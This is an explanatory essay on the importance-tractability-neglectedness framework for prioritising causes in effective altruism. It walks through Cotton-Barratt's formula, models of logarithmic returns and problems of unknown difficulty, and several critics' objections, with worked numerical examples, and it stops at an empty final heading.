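# Scale times tractability times neglectedness: how the ITN framework factors marginal impact

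## The three ratios and why their product is marginal impact

The ITN framework compares social problems by how much good one more dollar or year of work would do on each. ITN stands for importance, tractability and neglectedness, which roughly mean how much is at stake, how readily the problem yields to effort, and how little effort it already gets. Importance is also called scale, and tractability is also called solvability. Grantmakers use the framework to choose which fields to fund, and people who want to do good through their careers use it to choose what to work on. It comes from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find the most effective ways to help others.

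Marginal impact is the good done by one extra unit of resources on top of what others already spend. A donor with $10,000 cannot set humanity's total spending on malaria, only add $10,000 to it. For some purchases, such as bednets, trials and cost data allow a direct estimate of what the addition would achieve. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives three examples where this is much harder: political advocacy, where circumstances keep shifting; original research, where nobody knows how long a discovery will take; and any field whose methods nobody has studied well. The ITN framework is for cases like these.

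### The informal criteria

The first version of the framework had no formula. In May 2013 the charity evaluator GiveWell (2013) set out plans for GiveWell Labs, a project to advise large donors. Its staff had first looked for the best charities, then for the best individual projects, and had now decided to evaluate "causes" instead. A cause was roughly a set of problems whose workers tend to deal with one another and which an evaluator needs overlapping knowledge to judge. They made this change because, when they tried to assess the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, they could not get even a basic sense of its situation without a small survey of who else funded such work.

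GiveWell planned to ask three questions about each cause: what the problem is, what anyone could do about it, and who else is working on it. The staff wanted causes where philanthropic money was unusually scarce relative to the problem's importance and tractability. A first pass took about 20 hours in the quicker cases, and early subjects included climate change and the detection of near-Earth asteroids. GiveWell did not multiply the answers together. They were judgement calls, and it promised only to be open about them.

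According to an editor's note in Karnofsky (2013), *GiveWell Labs Update (September 2013)*, GiveWell Labs later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. The organization kept the criteria through these name changes. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, illustrates Open Philanthropy's "INT framework" with lead exposure, which does widespread harm to health and incomes in poorer countries, attracts little public or philanthropic money, and seems from early evidence to respond to intervention. Oehlsen treats the three criteria as proxies for expected cost-effectiveness, so they carry no independent weight if a good direct estimate is available.

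Used loosely, the criteria run into one another. Take a parasitic disease that almost nobody works on. It does well on neglectedness, obviously. It also does well on scale, since the disease stays common for want of anyone fighting it, and on tractability, since the cheapest treatments are still waiting for someone to pay for them. One fact, the absence of effort, has earned marks under three headings, and an evaluator who adds up the marks will believe that three considerations favour the disease when there is only one. 80,000 Hours cites double counting of this kind as a reason for moving to a quantitative version. (Robert Wiblin wrote the original of that article in April 2016 and has revised it since.)

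### The formula

The remedy is to fix what each factor measures, and above all its units. The EA Forum's *ITN framework*, a reference entry on effective altruism's main discussion site, credits the formal definitions to Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford University, and gives them as three ratios:

- scale = good done / percentage points of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage points of the problem solved / percent increase in resources
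- neglectedness = percent increase in resources / extra dollar (or extra worker)

Multiply them and the intermediate units go. "Percentage points solved" stands below the line in scale and above it in tractability. "Percent increase in resources" stands below the line in tractability and above it in neglectedness. What remains is

good done / extra dollar,

which is marginal impact.

Suppose that solving a problem completely would be worth 1,000,000 years of healthy life, that the world spends $10 million a year on it, and that doubling this spending would solve 5% of it. Scale is then 1,000,000 divided by 100, or 10,000 life-years per percentage point solved. A 100% increase in resources solves 5 percentage points, so tractability is 0.05 points per 1% increase. Since 1% of $10 million is $100,000, neglectedness is a 1% increase per $100,000. Multiplying scale by tractability gives 10,000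 × 0.05 = 500 life-years for each 1% increase. Dividing by the $100,000 cost gives 0.005 life-years per dollar, or $200 per life-year.

The whole doubling costs $10 million and gains 50,000 life-years, which confirms the figure of $200 per life-year. But dividing 5 points by 100 assumes that the last $100,000 of the doubling achieves as much as the first. If returns diminish, the first dollars do better than the $200 figure suggests. Dividing the million life-years by 100 similarly assumes that every point of the problem is worth the same.

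The percentages are expected values, so 80,000 Hours counts a 10% chance of solving a whole problem as equal to a guaranteed 10% reduction. This allows a risky vaccine project and a steady bednet programme to go into the same calculation. The period over which spending is counted also matters, as a note in 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* points out. Malaria nets last about two years, so the relevant figure is spending on nets over two years. A vaccine only needs to be invented once, so the relevant figure is all spending over the history of the research. Using one year's budget for a vaccine would make the field look more neglected than it is.

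The units also show where the double counting came from. In ordinary speech, a problem is tractable if a given sum of money achieves a lot, and that already depends on how crowded the field is. In the example, progress is 0.05 points per $100,000, and multiplying that by scale gives the marginal impact. Multiplying by neglectedness as well would count the small budget twice, and the units would no longer cancel. Measuring tractability as progress per *percent* of extra resources avoids this, because only neglectedness then accounts for the size of the budget.

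### The derivative form and its notation

Cotton-Barratt presented the formula in a 2016 talk, "Prospecting for Gold", where gold stands for whatever the listener values. In the edited transcript, Cotton-Barratt (2016), in *Effective altruism as mining for gold*, starts from the value of a little extra work and splits it into three terms. With V for value, S for progress towards a solution and W for the work going into the problem, the identity is

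dV/dW = [dV / (dS/S)] × [(dS/S) / (dW/W)] × [1/W].

Here dS/S is a proportional change in progress and dW/W is a proportional change in work. The first bracket is the value of a one percent increase in progress. The second is an elasticity, the percent change in progress that accompanies a one percent change in work. The third, (dW/W)/dW, simplifies to 1/W, where W is the total work, so a field with ten times the workers has a tenth of the neglectedness.

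This is close to the three ratios above, but those measure progress in percentage points of the whole problem, while the talk's notation measures it relative to the progress made so far. In *The Significance Persistence Contingency Framework*, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder write X for absolute progress, which they note corresponds to Cotton-Barratt's log S. They suggest that absolute changes are the natural choice when X is the percentage of the problem solved, while relative changes may suit a concrete count such as the number of bednets distributed.

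The choice changes scale and tractability but not the product. If 20% of the problem in the example is already solved, a 1% relative increase in progress is 0.2 percentage points, worth 2,000 life-years instead of 10,000. But 1% more resources still solves 0.05 percentage points, which is a relative gain of 0.25%. Scale is a fifth as large and tractability is five times as large, so the product is still 2,000 × 0.25 = 500 life-years. Multiplying a scale figure from one convention by a tractability figure from the other would give an answer wrong by a factor of five.

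Cotton-Barratt calls the factoring "mathematically trivial", since it only adds terms that cancel one another out. In an earlier draft of the transcript, the speaker justified the formula by showing that the terms cancel, and Cotton-Barratt objected in a comment that the cancelling was never in doubt. The claim that needs defending is that the three factors are easier to interpret or measure than their product.

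The defence is fairly good for two of the factors. Health statistics give some idea of how much harm a disease does, and budgets give some idea of who is spending how much. But 80,000 Hours says tractability is typically the hardest of the three to score, because it means predicting the future and not just measuring what exists. So the factoring puts most of the guesswork into one term but doesn't remove it. Looking back on the talk, Cotton-Barratt is sure that the factorisation is correct but less sure that it helps with measurement, and argues that it does mainly because it loosely matches an informal framework that people already seemed to find useful. That is evidence that the formula is convenient, but not that people who use it make better estimates.

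### Readings that are easy to confuse

80,000 Hours defines tractability in one place as the fraction of the problem that doubling resources would solve, and in another as the fraction of the *remaining* problem. These are the same for a problem nobody has worked on, but they can differ widely for an old one. Suppose earlier work has dealt with 60% of the million life-years in the example, leaving 400,000. If a doubling solves 5% of the whole problem, it gains 50,000 life-years at $200 each. If it solves 5% of the remainder, it gains 20,000 at $500 each. Either definition works as long as scale is measured over the same base, the whole problem or the remainder. Using 5% of the remainder as tractability and the value of the whole problem as scale would make the work in this example look two and a half times as good as it is.

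In practice, people often measure what remains of a problem after existing efforts. For example, 80,000 Hours attributes 8% of the world's ill-health to cancer and 2.7% to malaria, and those figures already reflect the effects of existing cancer treatment and bednets.

"Neglected" can also mean either that few people work on a problem or that fewer work on it than should. Cotton-Barratt prefers the word "uncrowdedness" for this reason, and the term 1/W captures only the first sense. Perpetual motion machines are extremely uncrowded because their tractability is zero, which also makes the product zero, as it should be.

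Yet 80,000 Hours adds that neglectedness is a good sign only where other people neglect the problem "for bad reasons". I think this is better read as advice about estimating tractability than as a return to the second sense, because other people's absence is a clue to what they know.

Almost two thirds of global ill-health results from ageing, but only a handful of institutes work on preventing the causes of ageing, partly because many scientists believe the problem is very hard. People may also neglect a problem because they do not value those who would benefit, as 80,000 Hours believes is true of future generations. Neglect of this kind is not evidence that the problem is hard.

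The word "priority" causes the most friction among people who don't use the framework. Cotton-Barratt imagines two gold deposits, a small one that is easy to dig and a large one that is harder. The first miner should go to the small deposit and the next ten to the large one, so which deposit has priority depends on whether the question is about the next miner or the whole workforce. Cotton-Barratt calls these marginal and absolute priority, and thinks marginal priority is the right notion for individuals and small groups, while absolute priority is often the right one for what society as a whole should do.

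Suppose a second problem is ten times as large as the one in the earlier example, at 10 million life-years, and receives a hundred times the money, at $1 billion a year. If doubling its funding would again solve 5% of the problem, that would gain 500,000 life-years for $1 billion, or $2,000 each, so the next dollar does ten times as much good on the smaller problem. But if the 5% figure held at every level of spending, the best division of the world's money would still give the larger problem ten times the budget of the smaller one. The larger problem therefore has higher absolute priority, but lower marginal priority because it now gets a hundred times as much.

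Cotton-Barratt gives the example of climate change, which may deserve a very large share of the world's total spending and still be a poor choice for an extra donor, given the attention it already gets. Cotton-Barratt grants that this sounds controversial, and says it holds only if other problems are much more under-resourced and the donor doesn't have a far better way of making progress than the usual work in the field.

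### From the 2014 model to the 2017 definition

Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, modelled research problems whose difficulty nobody knows in advance and derived a formula for the expected benefit per dollar. The formula resembled the three-factor approach that GiveWell and 80,000 Hours already used, and it gave tractability a mathematical meaning. It reached its best-known form a little over two years later, in the 2016 talk.

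Until February 2017, 80,000 Hours scored tractability on a qualitative scale. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (80,000 Hours, 2017) redefined it as the percentage of a problem that doubling resources would solve, crediting Cotton-Barratt's work in particular. It also narrowed neglectedness to money and labour deliberately directed at a problem, because 80,000 Hours had found it impractical to count incidental help. For example, ordinary biomedical research probably accounts for most of the progress against ageing. Excluding it makes ageing look more neglected, but doubling the small deliberate effort then solves a smaller share of the problem, so the lower tractability offsets the higher neglectedness.

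On the new definition, doubling the resources spent on a problem might remove 10% to 100% of the damage where progress is easy and only 1% where it is slow. 80,000 Hours described the result as mathematically clean and less dependent on assumptions, but conceded that tractability was still hard to quantify.

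## When each doubling of effort solves the same share

The identity behind the ITN framework holds however progress responds to money, so no prediction follows from it alone. Suppose a charity clears landmines at a fixed cost per mine, and each $1 million removes 1% of a country's mines. Doubling spending from $1 million removes another 1%, while doubling it from $10 million removes another 10%. Neglectedness is ten times lower at the larger budget and tractability is ten times higher, so an extra dollar clears the same number of mines at either budget. A donor would therefore gain nothing by choosing the smaller programme because it is more neglected.

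Neglectedness raises a problem's marginal impact only if lower tractability doesn't cancel the effect. People usually also assume that scale and tractability stay constant as resources grow. Marginal impact is then c/R, where c is a constant and R is total resources. Total impact is therefore c × ln R plus a constant, where ln is the natural logarithm, so returns are called logarithmic. Going from $10 million to $20 million solves as much of the problem as going from $20 million to $40 million, and each doubling halves what the next dollar achieves.

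The assumption also lets us calculate how the cost per life-year rises in the earlier example, where doubling a $10 million budget gained 50,000 life-years at an average of $200 each. Raising the total from R to 2R gains c × ln 2, an average of c × ln 2 / R per dollar. The first dollar gains c/R, which is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, times that average. It therefore buys life-years at about $139 each, and the last dollar buys them at about $277.

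No real problem can follow this curve at every level of funding. The first dollar would do infinite good, and solving another 5% of the problem with each doubling would eventually solve more than all of it. The assumption applies only to budgets reasonably close to the present one.

80,000 Hours holds that returns "most likely diminish logarithmically", though it allows that they might increase at very small scales. Cotton-Barratt's talk illustrates diminishing returns with mining, where the first arrivals pick nuggets off the ground, later ones need shovels, and the last need heavy machinery. This example doesn't show that returns are logarithmic, because many other curves also flatten out. The argument for a logarithmic curve starts from our ignorance about how hard a problem is.

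### The box model

Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) deals with one-off problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to within a factor of ten, such as building an economical fusion reactor. Giving every child a laptop would also be hard, but its cost is easy to estimate. In the model, each problem is solved completely once spending reaches a threshold D, and spending less achieves nothing.

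Not knowing D to within a factor of ten means, roughly, that no range from X to 10X holds more than 30% of the probability. On a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold step has the same width, such beliefs make a low, wide hump. Cotton-Barratt replaces the hump with a flat-topped box running from x, the least that a solution could plausibly cost, to y, the most. The box is ln(y/x) wide, and spending z covers ln(z/x) of it, so

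chance of success by z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

If x is $1 million and y is $10 billion, the chance of success by the time spending reaches $100 million is one half. Every tenfold increase in spending adds 25 percentage points, and every doubling adds about 7.5. These logarithmic returns come entirely from the spread of the funder's beliefs, since the problem itself has no gradual progress.

The slope of this formula, 1/(z ln(y/x)), is the next dollar's chance of success as judged before any work begins. A funder who has already spent z without success knows more, namely that D is greater than z. The part of the box below z drops out, the remainder is only ln(y/z) wide, and the next unit's chance rises to

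1 / (z ln(y/z)).

In the example, if the first $100 million fails, the next $1 million has a 0.22% chance of success, compared with 0.11% under the original estimate. The formula becomes unreliable as z approaches y. Once z passes about 37% of y, the next dollar's chance of success starts to rise, because the model assumes the solution costs no more than y. A real funder at that point should probably start to doubt y.

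Cotton-Barratt admits that the box is crude, but thinks its central part is seldom wrong by much more than a factor of two in a typical case. It does worse if the problem contains a large, predictable task, since no solution can take less effort than that task. It also does worse if a slow but certain method already exists, because probability then piles up at the amount of effort that method requires. Someone who dislikes the box's hard edges can use a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail and no upper bound. The chance that the next unit of effort succeeds is then α/z, where α governs the thickness of the tail and the denominator z is still past effort.

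### From a chance of success to kB/z

Cotton-Barratt values that chance by imagining a sole funder who can spend a dollar on research today or bank it for a year and then spend it on the same research. Spending it now adds a k/z chance of having the solution a year sooner, where z is past spending and k combines all the other factors. If having the solution for a year is worth B, spending the dollar now has an expected gain of kB/z, compared with a year's interest from banking it.

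All three factors appear in Cotton-Barratt's result, with B for scale, 1/z for neglectedness and k for tractability, although Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce them. Cotton-Barratt counts this as some evidence that the informal framework is robust. It is, but the 1/z follows directly from beliefs about difficulty that are flat on a logarithmic scale. The derivation therefore gives a reason to divide by past spending when nobody knows how hard a problem is, but not for work like handing out bednets, where the cost of each further step is roughly known. Cotton-Barratt leaves such work out of the model.

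The derivation also clarifies tractability, which had been the vaguest of the three factors. In the box model, k is p/ln(y/z), where z is past spending and p is the probability that spending y will be enough. Cotton-Barratt multiplies this by a correction for cases where the box model is badly wrong. For a perpetual motion machine, p is close to zero. For travel to other stars, the correction is small, since a solution may exist but certainly not near present spending. For problems that might be easy and might be very hard, the logarithm remains, and it limits the effect of a bad guess about y. If y is a hundred times past spending, ln(y/z) is 4.6, and if y is a million times past spending, it is 13.8. A ten-thousandfold disagreement about how much work may be needed therefore changes k by a factor of three.

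Most donors are not sole funders, and few fields keep a record of everything anyone has ever spent on them. Cotton-Barratt therefore derives a version that uses this year's spending. Suppose other people's spending grows at a steady rate f and doesn't react to the extra dollar. The dollar then keeps the total slightly ahead in every later year until the solution arrives, and in each of those years the lead is worth kB divided by the total so far. Since the totals grow at rate f, these yearly gains add up to about kB/(fz). Under steady growth fz is simply this year's spending, R. (At 5% growth, past spending comes to about 20 times the current budget.) The extra dollar is therefore worth about

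pB / (R ln(y/z)).

Yearly spending can stand in for past spending only while growth is steady. After a deep cut, a field can have a small budget and a long history of failure, so its budget alone would make it look more neglected than it is. The formula also assumes the present value of a year's benefit stays constant, and it leaves out the money other funders save when the solution comes early. Cotton-Barratt thinks counting those savings would rarely change the answer by more than a factor of two.

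As an example, Cotton-Barratt supposes that working fusion would be worth $1,000 billion a year, that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reaches 100 times its present level. Since ln 100 is 4.6, an extra dollar is worth 0.5 × 1,000 / (5 × 4.6), or about $22 to society. The inputs are rough guesses, and Cotton-Barratt asks for better ones before anyone relies on the result. The result is less sensitive to the spending multiple than to the yearly benefit. Raising the multiple from 100 to 10,000 would lower the result to $11, and so would halving the benefit.

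### Whole fields

The box model describes what a funder should expect from a single problem before knowing how it turns out. Cotton-Barratt argues that in a research field, which contains many problems, the logarithmic pattern should also appear in the actual record. This requires that the problems' difficulties be spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, that benefits be unrelated to difficulty, and that no single discovery dwarf the rest. Problems that take between 10 and 100 units of effort are then about as numerous as those that take between 100 and 1,000. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each band takes ten times as much effort as the one before and yields about the same benefit.

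Researchers don't know in advance which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt also considered two extremes. In one, they have perfect knowledge and always take the problem with the best remaining ratio of benefit to cost. In the other, they know nothing and work on all the problems in parallel. Returns under perfect knowledge are still roughly logarithmic over a central range. For parallel work, Cotton-Barratt used a spreadsheet to model 100 equally valuable problems, each 1.05 times as hard as the last. If returns were logarithmic, marginal value would halve between 1,000 and 2,000 units of total effort, but it fell by a factor of only about 1.4. With 200 problems, which cover a wider range of difficulty, it fell by a factor of 1.9.

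The shortfall arises because the list runs out. After 1,000 units the researchers have solved 58 of the 100 problems, and after 2,000 they have solved 81, so each remaining problem gets a growing share of the effort. Cotton-Barratt suspects that this is an artefact, since work in a real field usually raises more questions than it closes. That seems right for most sciences. But the spreadsheet is built with evenly spread difficulties, so it can test whether the order of work upsets the pattern, but not whether real problems are spread that way. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) uses real data on drug approvals, the fall in production costs with experience, quality of life and the history of research.

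The returns curve depends on how opportunities are distributed. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a post on the EA Forum, models how much money a field could absorb at each level of cost-effectiveness. If that amount follows a power law and donors take the best opportunities first, marginal value is proportional to total spending raised to the power −η. Returns are logarithmic when η is 1, and Cotton-Barratt's 100 problems fit this case. Open Philanthropy treats the returns to its own grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it modelled GiveWell's with an η of 0.375. If one field has a hundred times the money of another, other things equal, its next dollar is 1% as valuable under logarithmic returns and about 18% as valuable with an η of 0.375.

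### How far tractability can vary

If returns are logarithmic, problems may differ in tractability only within limits, as Thomas Kwa argues in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* (2022). In the post's opening example, Amy thinks that cause A is 300 times larger in scale than cause B. Bernard agrees, but wants to fund B anyway, because A might be 100 times less tractable. Kwa thinks Bernard's claim is much stronger than it sounds.

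1. Each doubling of resources solves a similar share of a problem, in expectation.
2. Take as a baseline a problem with a 10% chance of solution per doubling.
3. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to reach the same 10%. Most problems that are solvable in theory would do better than that.
4. A problem ten times more tractable would be almost certain to fall to a single doubling. Such problems are rare among those that are also large and neglected.
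5. So most problems worth considering lie within a factor of ten of the baseline on either side, which is a 100-fold range.

By comparison, the scoring table at 80,000 Hours allows tractability to vary 10,000-fold, from 0.01% of a problem per doubling to all of it.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, which rests on intuition about examples. Kwa thought that 1,000 times the resources would give humanity much better than a 10% chance of starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis. A commenter asked whether Kwa was assuming the conclusion. Kwa answered that the argument assumed tractability changes little with neglectedness, and that the narrow range followed from that assumption.

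The box model offers some independent support. A doubling adds 30 percentage points to the chance of success in a box spanning one order of magnitude and still adds 3 in a box spanning ten, so even enormous uncertainty about difficulty produces only a tenfold spread. If a doubling adds far less than 3 points, the problem is probably impossible or present spending lies outside the box. For a problem at the bottom of the 80,000 Hours table, reaching even a 10% chance of success would take 1,000 doublings, which is more than anyone could ever carry out, so nobody could tell it from an impossible problem.

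Kwa names three kinds of exception. Some tasks have linear returns, like paying people to haul trash out of a backyard, where twice the money removes about twice the trash. For such tasks, Kwa would drop neglectedness and multiply scale by the share of the problem that each dollar solves. Other problems may be impossible, such as teleportation if the laws of physics forbid it. Still others have no known plan of attack. Kwa quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who recalled that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, though any of them would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize, because "we do not have an attack". Someone who wants teleportation may do best to study another part of physics in the hope that it helps.

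Cotton-Barratt replied to Kwa that logarithmic returns are "essentially an ignorance prior", a starting belief for people who know nothing about a problem's structure, and gave COVID vaccines as an example where people knew a lot. When COVID emerged, nobody had yet spent anything on a vaccine. Going from $1 million to $2 million would still have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could pay for distributing doses to billions of people, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have improved the odds appreciably. Early money can sometimes be useful because it attracts later money, but here the later money was obviously coming anyway.

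So an extremely neglected problem can have increasing returns at first, with the next dollar doing less than a later one would. Another commenter on Kwa's post had studied adaptation to extreme heat as a possible area for donors and found no organisations working on it, so there was nowhere to send the money. A donor could perhaps pay to start one, but the return would depend on what it costs to build an organisation, and dividing by a budget close to zero doesn't help estimate that return.

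### All-or-nothing problems

Cash transfers to very poor people do good gradually, and each further 1% of progress is worth about as much as the last. Fin Moorhouse's *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (2024) contrasts this with problems where the benefit comes only on completion. Its examples are a cruise liner, whose builders know the cost to within a factor of two or three, and Fermat's last theorem, which might have taken Fermat six more months but took mathematicians more than three centuries.

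If the cost is known, marginal impact is a poor guide. It is zero for every dollar short of the one that finishes the ship, and a donor has to look at the whole remaining bill. Uncertainty about the cost smooths this out. When difficulty lies in a box from x to y, raising total effort from z₀ to z₁ adds

ln(z₁/z₀) / ln(y/x)

to the chance of success, provided both amounts lie inside the box. A doubling adds about 15 percentage points if the box spans two orders of magnitude, and about 5 if it spans six.

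Moorhouse worries that people reason from a single best guess. Suppose the best guess is that a problem will take one and a half times the effort the world plans to make, and a movement can double the planned effort. On that guess, the world would fall short without the movement and succeed with it. Crediting the movement with the full value of the solution for that reason overstates its contribution nearly sevenfold in the narrower of those two boxes and twentyfold in the wider one, though the contribution can still be well worth making. Moorhouse doubts that anyone makes the mistake so blatantly, but thinks that people drift towards it and might do so with AI alignment.

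Commenting on the post, Cotton-Barratt pointed out that a best guess can also mislead in the other direction. If it puts the solution out of reach even with the extra effort, that effort looks worthless, even though it still adds its 5 or 15 points. Cotton-Barratt also observed that extra work on such problems often brings a solution forward, as the fusion formula assumes, instead of deciding whether there will ever be one. Moorhouse accepted the first point and explained that the model was meant for solutions needed by some date.

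*Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), which Moorhouse later wrote with Carlo Leonardo Attubato for the research group Forethought, uses a related model to study uncertainty about whether an outcome will happen by default. For example, a city bill may seem to have even odds of passing. If the council members are undecided, lobbying may tip the vote. If they will follow the mayor, who has already decided privately, lobbying does little. In the model, a unit of effort always shifts the logarithm of the odds by the same amount, so its effect on a probability p is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for a bill that truly has a 50% chance and about 0.01 for one whose chance is either 1% or 99%, so the same lobbying has about 1/25 of the effect on the second bill.

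Moorhouse applies the model to the chance that a civilisation that survives will achieve most of what it could. Moorhouse's best guesses imply that uncertainty about this chance makes effort about 60% less effective than it would be if the chance were known. Moorhouse remarks that even a twofold change feels small when so much else is unknown.

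## Objections to the factoring and the replies

Nobody disputes the algebra of the ITN formula, so the objections concern what happens when people put estimates into it.

### Whether the factoring is redundant

John Halstead, then at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, argued in 2019 that the formula defeats its own purpose. People use ITN because they can't estimate marginal impact, but anyone who knows all three factors as 80,000 Hours defines them can multiply them to get it. Halstead concludes that such a person must already have had that information, and had no reason to work out neglectedness.

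The factoring can still be useful because someone may be able to estimate the three factors without already having an estimate of marginal impact, just as a surveyor can measure a field's sides before calculating its area. A commenter on Halstead's post gave the example of technical AI safety research. The commenter would struggle to say how much good $1,000 would do there, but felt somewhat more confident guessing the value of a solution, the share of the problem that doubling the effort would solve, and current spending. The identity ensures that these three guesses are enough to estimate marginal impact.

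Making the terms cancel is easy, though. Sasha Cooper (2017), in *Against neglectedness*, pointed out that one could just as well multiply "good done per dragon in Westeros" by "dragons in Westeros per extra dollar", Westeros being the fictional continent of *Game of Thrones*. The dragons cancel just as the percentages do, but the ITN framework at least uses budgets, which people can look up.

Tractability is the doubtful case. Another commenter thought that guessing what a 10% increase in spending would achieve is no easier than guessing what a fixed sum would achieve, since both require some idea of what the whole solution costs. If an evaluator does estimate tractability that way, Halstead is right. Suppose the evaluator guesses that $100,000 would solve 0.05 percentage points of the problem with a $10 million budget from the earlier example, and rewrites this as 0.05 points per 1% increase.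 Multiplying by neglectedness then returns the original guess. But if the evaluator has noticed that doubling the effort on similar problems solves about 5% of each, the budget adds information, because the evaluator can use it to turn that general pattern into an estimate for this problem.

Halstead prefers a direct estimate wherever one is workable, because it doesn't require measuring the whole problem or adding up all the spending on it. One of Halstead's examples comes from the economist Lant Pritchett. At $150,000 each, the world's 40,000 or so economists cost $6 billion a year, or $300 billion over fifty years. China's change of economic strategy produced about $14 trillion of extra output. If the economists' work made that change 4 percentage points more likely, the expected gain was $560 billion, or $1.87 per dollar spent. The anti-poverty programme that Pritchett uses for comparison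 returned $1.72 per dollar. This comparison doesn't require estimating how large a problem economic growth solves or how neglected economics is. However, the 4 points are a guess, and at 3 points economics would return less than the programme.

Grantmakers make more detailed estimates of this kind. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* describes a $350,000 grant to develop a cheap portable scanner that detects lead in paint. The organization measures benefits in units worth as much as $1 given to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and it values a year of healthy life at 100,000 units. Coefficient Giving's *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025) sets out the steps:

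1. Paint causes 5% of the lead burden in low- and middle-income countries. Countries with 20% of the burden would adopt the scanner, so it could affect 1% of the total.
2. There is a 50% chance that the project validates the method well enough for regulators to use it.
3. Where regulators use it, exposure from paint falls by 32%. The expected cut in the lead burden is therefore 0.5 × 1% × 32%, or 0.16%.
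4. The burden is about 2.3 trillion units, so a 0.16% cut is worth about 3.65 billion.
5. The grant brings the method forward by eight years. Development deserves 10% of the credit for the results, and the funder deserves 80% of that. This leaves about 2.3 billion units.

Dividing by the cost gives about 6,500 units per dollar, or a year of healthy life for about $15. Coefficient Giving normally requires about 2,000 units per dollar. Its staff found that the grant still passes if any one input is at the pessimistic end of its range. However, it can fail if two inputs are pessimistic. The stated ranges allow halving both the share of countries that adopt the scanner and the credit for development, which lowers the result to about 1,600.

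This calculation keeps scale, because it includes the whole lead burden, but drops neglectedness, because it leaves out what the world spends on the problem. Other people's efforts still affect the answer, since the eight years depend on a judgement about how soon the method would have arrived without the grant. Similarly, for a trial of a cholesterol drug against tuberculosis, Coefficient Giving first assumed that its grant would bring the treatment forward by one year. Staff later thought three years was more accurate, partly because the researchers had few other sources of money. A direct estimate can therefore leave out a field's total spending, but it still has to allow for what other funders would do.

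80,000 Hours agrees that comparing interventions directly is sensible where the data exist and the outcomes are comparable. *Understanding and evaluating EA's cause prioritisation*, a chapter of Michael Plant's thesis, goes further. It allows that a single factor can rule out a problem that nobody can solve, that others will solve anyway, or that is tiny, just as someone planning a holiday can reject an expensive country without looking at its towns. But Plant argues that rating the remaining problems really means rating the best known solution to each, because there is no other source for the numbers. That seems right for malaria but less convincing for research on problems of unknown difficulty, where the box model gives a chance of success per doubling before anyone has a particular solution in mind.

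### Neglectedness as a separate factor

Halstead and another critic, Michael Wiebe, both define tractability as the share of a problem solved per extra dollar. Halstead treats crowding as one of several influences on tractability, along with political opposition, economic incentives and the need for coordination. Wiebe draws tractability as a curve that falls as resources grow, and calls a field's current position on the curve its "crowdedness". Marginal impact is then scale times tractability, without a separate factor for neglectedness.

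In the earlier example, Halstead and Wiebe would simply record 0.05 points per $100,000, and marginal impact would come out the same.

The two definitions differ in what stays constant when the budget changes. Tractability in the 80,000 Hours sense stays constant under logarithmic returns, while progress per dollar stays constant when every dollar solves the same amount of the problem, as in the landmine example. Plant therefore argues that an evaluator needs all three factors when returns diminish and only two when they are constant. So people can choose whichever definition suits the returns they expect, provided they don't mix the two.

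Wiebe's own argument that low crowding can never make up for low tractability shows how easily two meanings of tractability get mixed. The claim is true if tractability means progress per dollar at today's budget, which already reflects crowding, but false if it means the whole curve of progress per dollar at each budget. For example, if one field's progress per dollar is 1/R and another's is 5/R, where R is the field's budget in millions of dollars, the first field's curve is lower at every budget. But the first field at $1 million still achieves twice as much per dollar as the second at $10 million.

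Wiebe also objects to the point scores that 80,000 Hours uses, in which two points stand for a factor of ten. A problem with 0 for scale, 0 for tractability and 12 for neglectedness beats one with 4, 4 and 2. This ranking looks absurd only if a score of 0 means zero scale or zero tractability. In the 80,000 Hours tables, the first problem causes the loss of 100 years of healthy life annually, doubling the effort would solve 0.01% of it, and its budget is at most $100,000. The second causes the loss of 10,000 years, doubling the effort would solve 1% of it, and its budget is $10 billion. The first is a hundred times smaller and a hundred times less tractable, but its budget is 100,000 times smaller, so a dollar spent on it does ten times as much good.

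Cooper objects that neglectedness depends on both a donor's gift and what everyone else has given. Adding $100 to $100,000 is a 0.1% increase, while adding $200 to $1 million is only a 0.02% increase, even though the gift is larger. This would be a problem if people used the percentage alone, but the formula multiplies it by the progress from each percent increase. Cooper would prefer to measure progress per extra person or dollar, as Halstead and Wiebe do, so this part of the dispute is only about definitions.

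The rest of Cooper's essay is about how much crowding lowers returns in practice. Early work in a field may uncover easy opportunities that nobody knew about, and large problems may take longer to run out of them. People also don't always choose the most effective work. Of 76 British animal charities on a Wikipedia list, Cooper counted four that seemed to focus on factory farming. If earlier arrivals passed over the best opportunities, some should remain even in a crowded field. A commenter replied that people who choose at random still take some of the best ones by chance, so a newcomer who chooses well finds fewer left. This is a fair defence of diminishing returns, but it gives no reason to expect them to diminish as fast as 1/R.

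The neglectedness factor also causes a practical problem. Trevor Levin, in *tlevin's quick takes*, often hears "but that's not neglected" as a reason to leave something alone, and would rather people looked directly at importance and tractability at the current margin. Levin notes that the world spends over $2 trillion on scientific research, yet Open Philanthropy's science programme was still able to support Nobel Prize-winning work on protein design. One reply was that every neglected field is part of a crowded one, so such successes are a reason to look for the neglected parts. Another was that if other funders are ready to pay for a project, it will happen anyway, however important and tractable it is. Marginal impact excludes whatever would have happened anyway, so Levin's approach can account for this, but only if the evaluator asks what other funders would do.

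#### When nobody has spent anything

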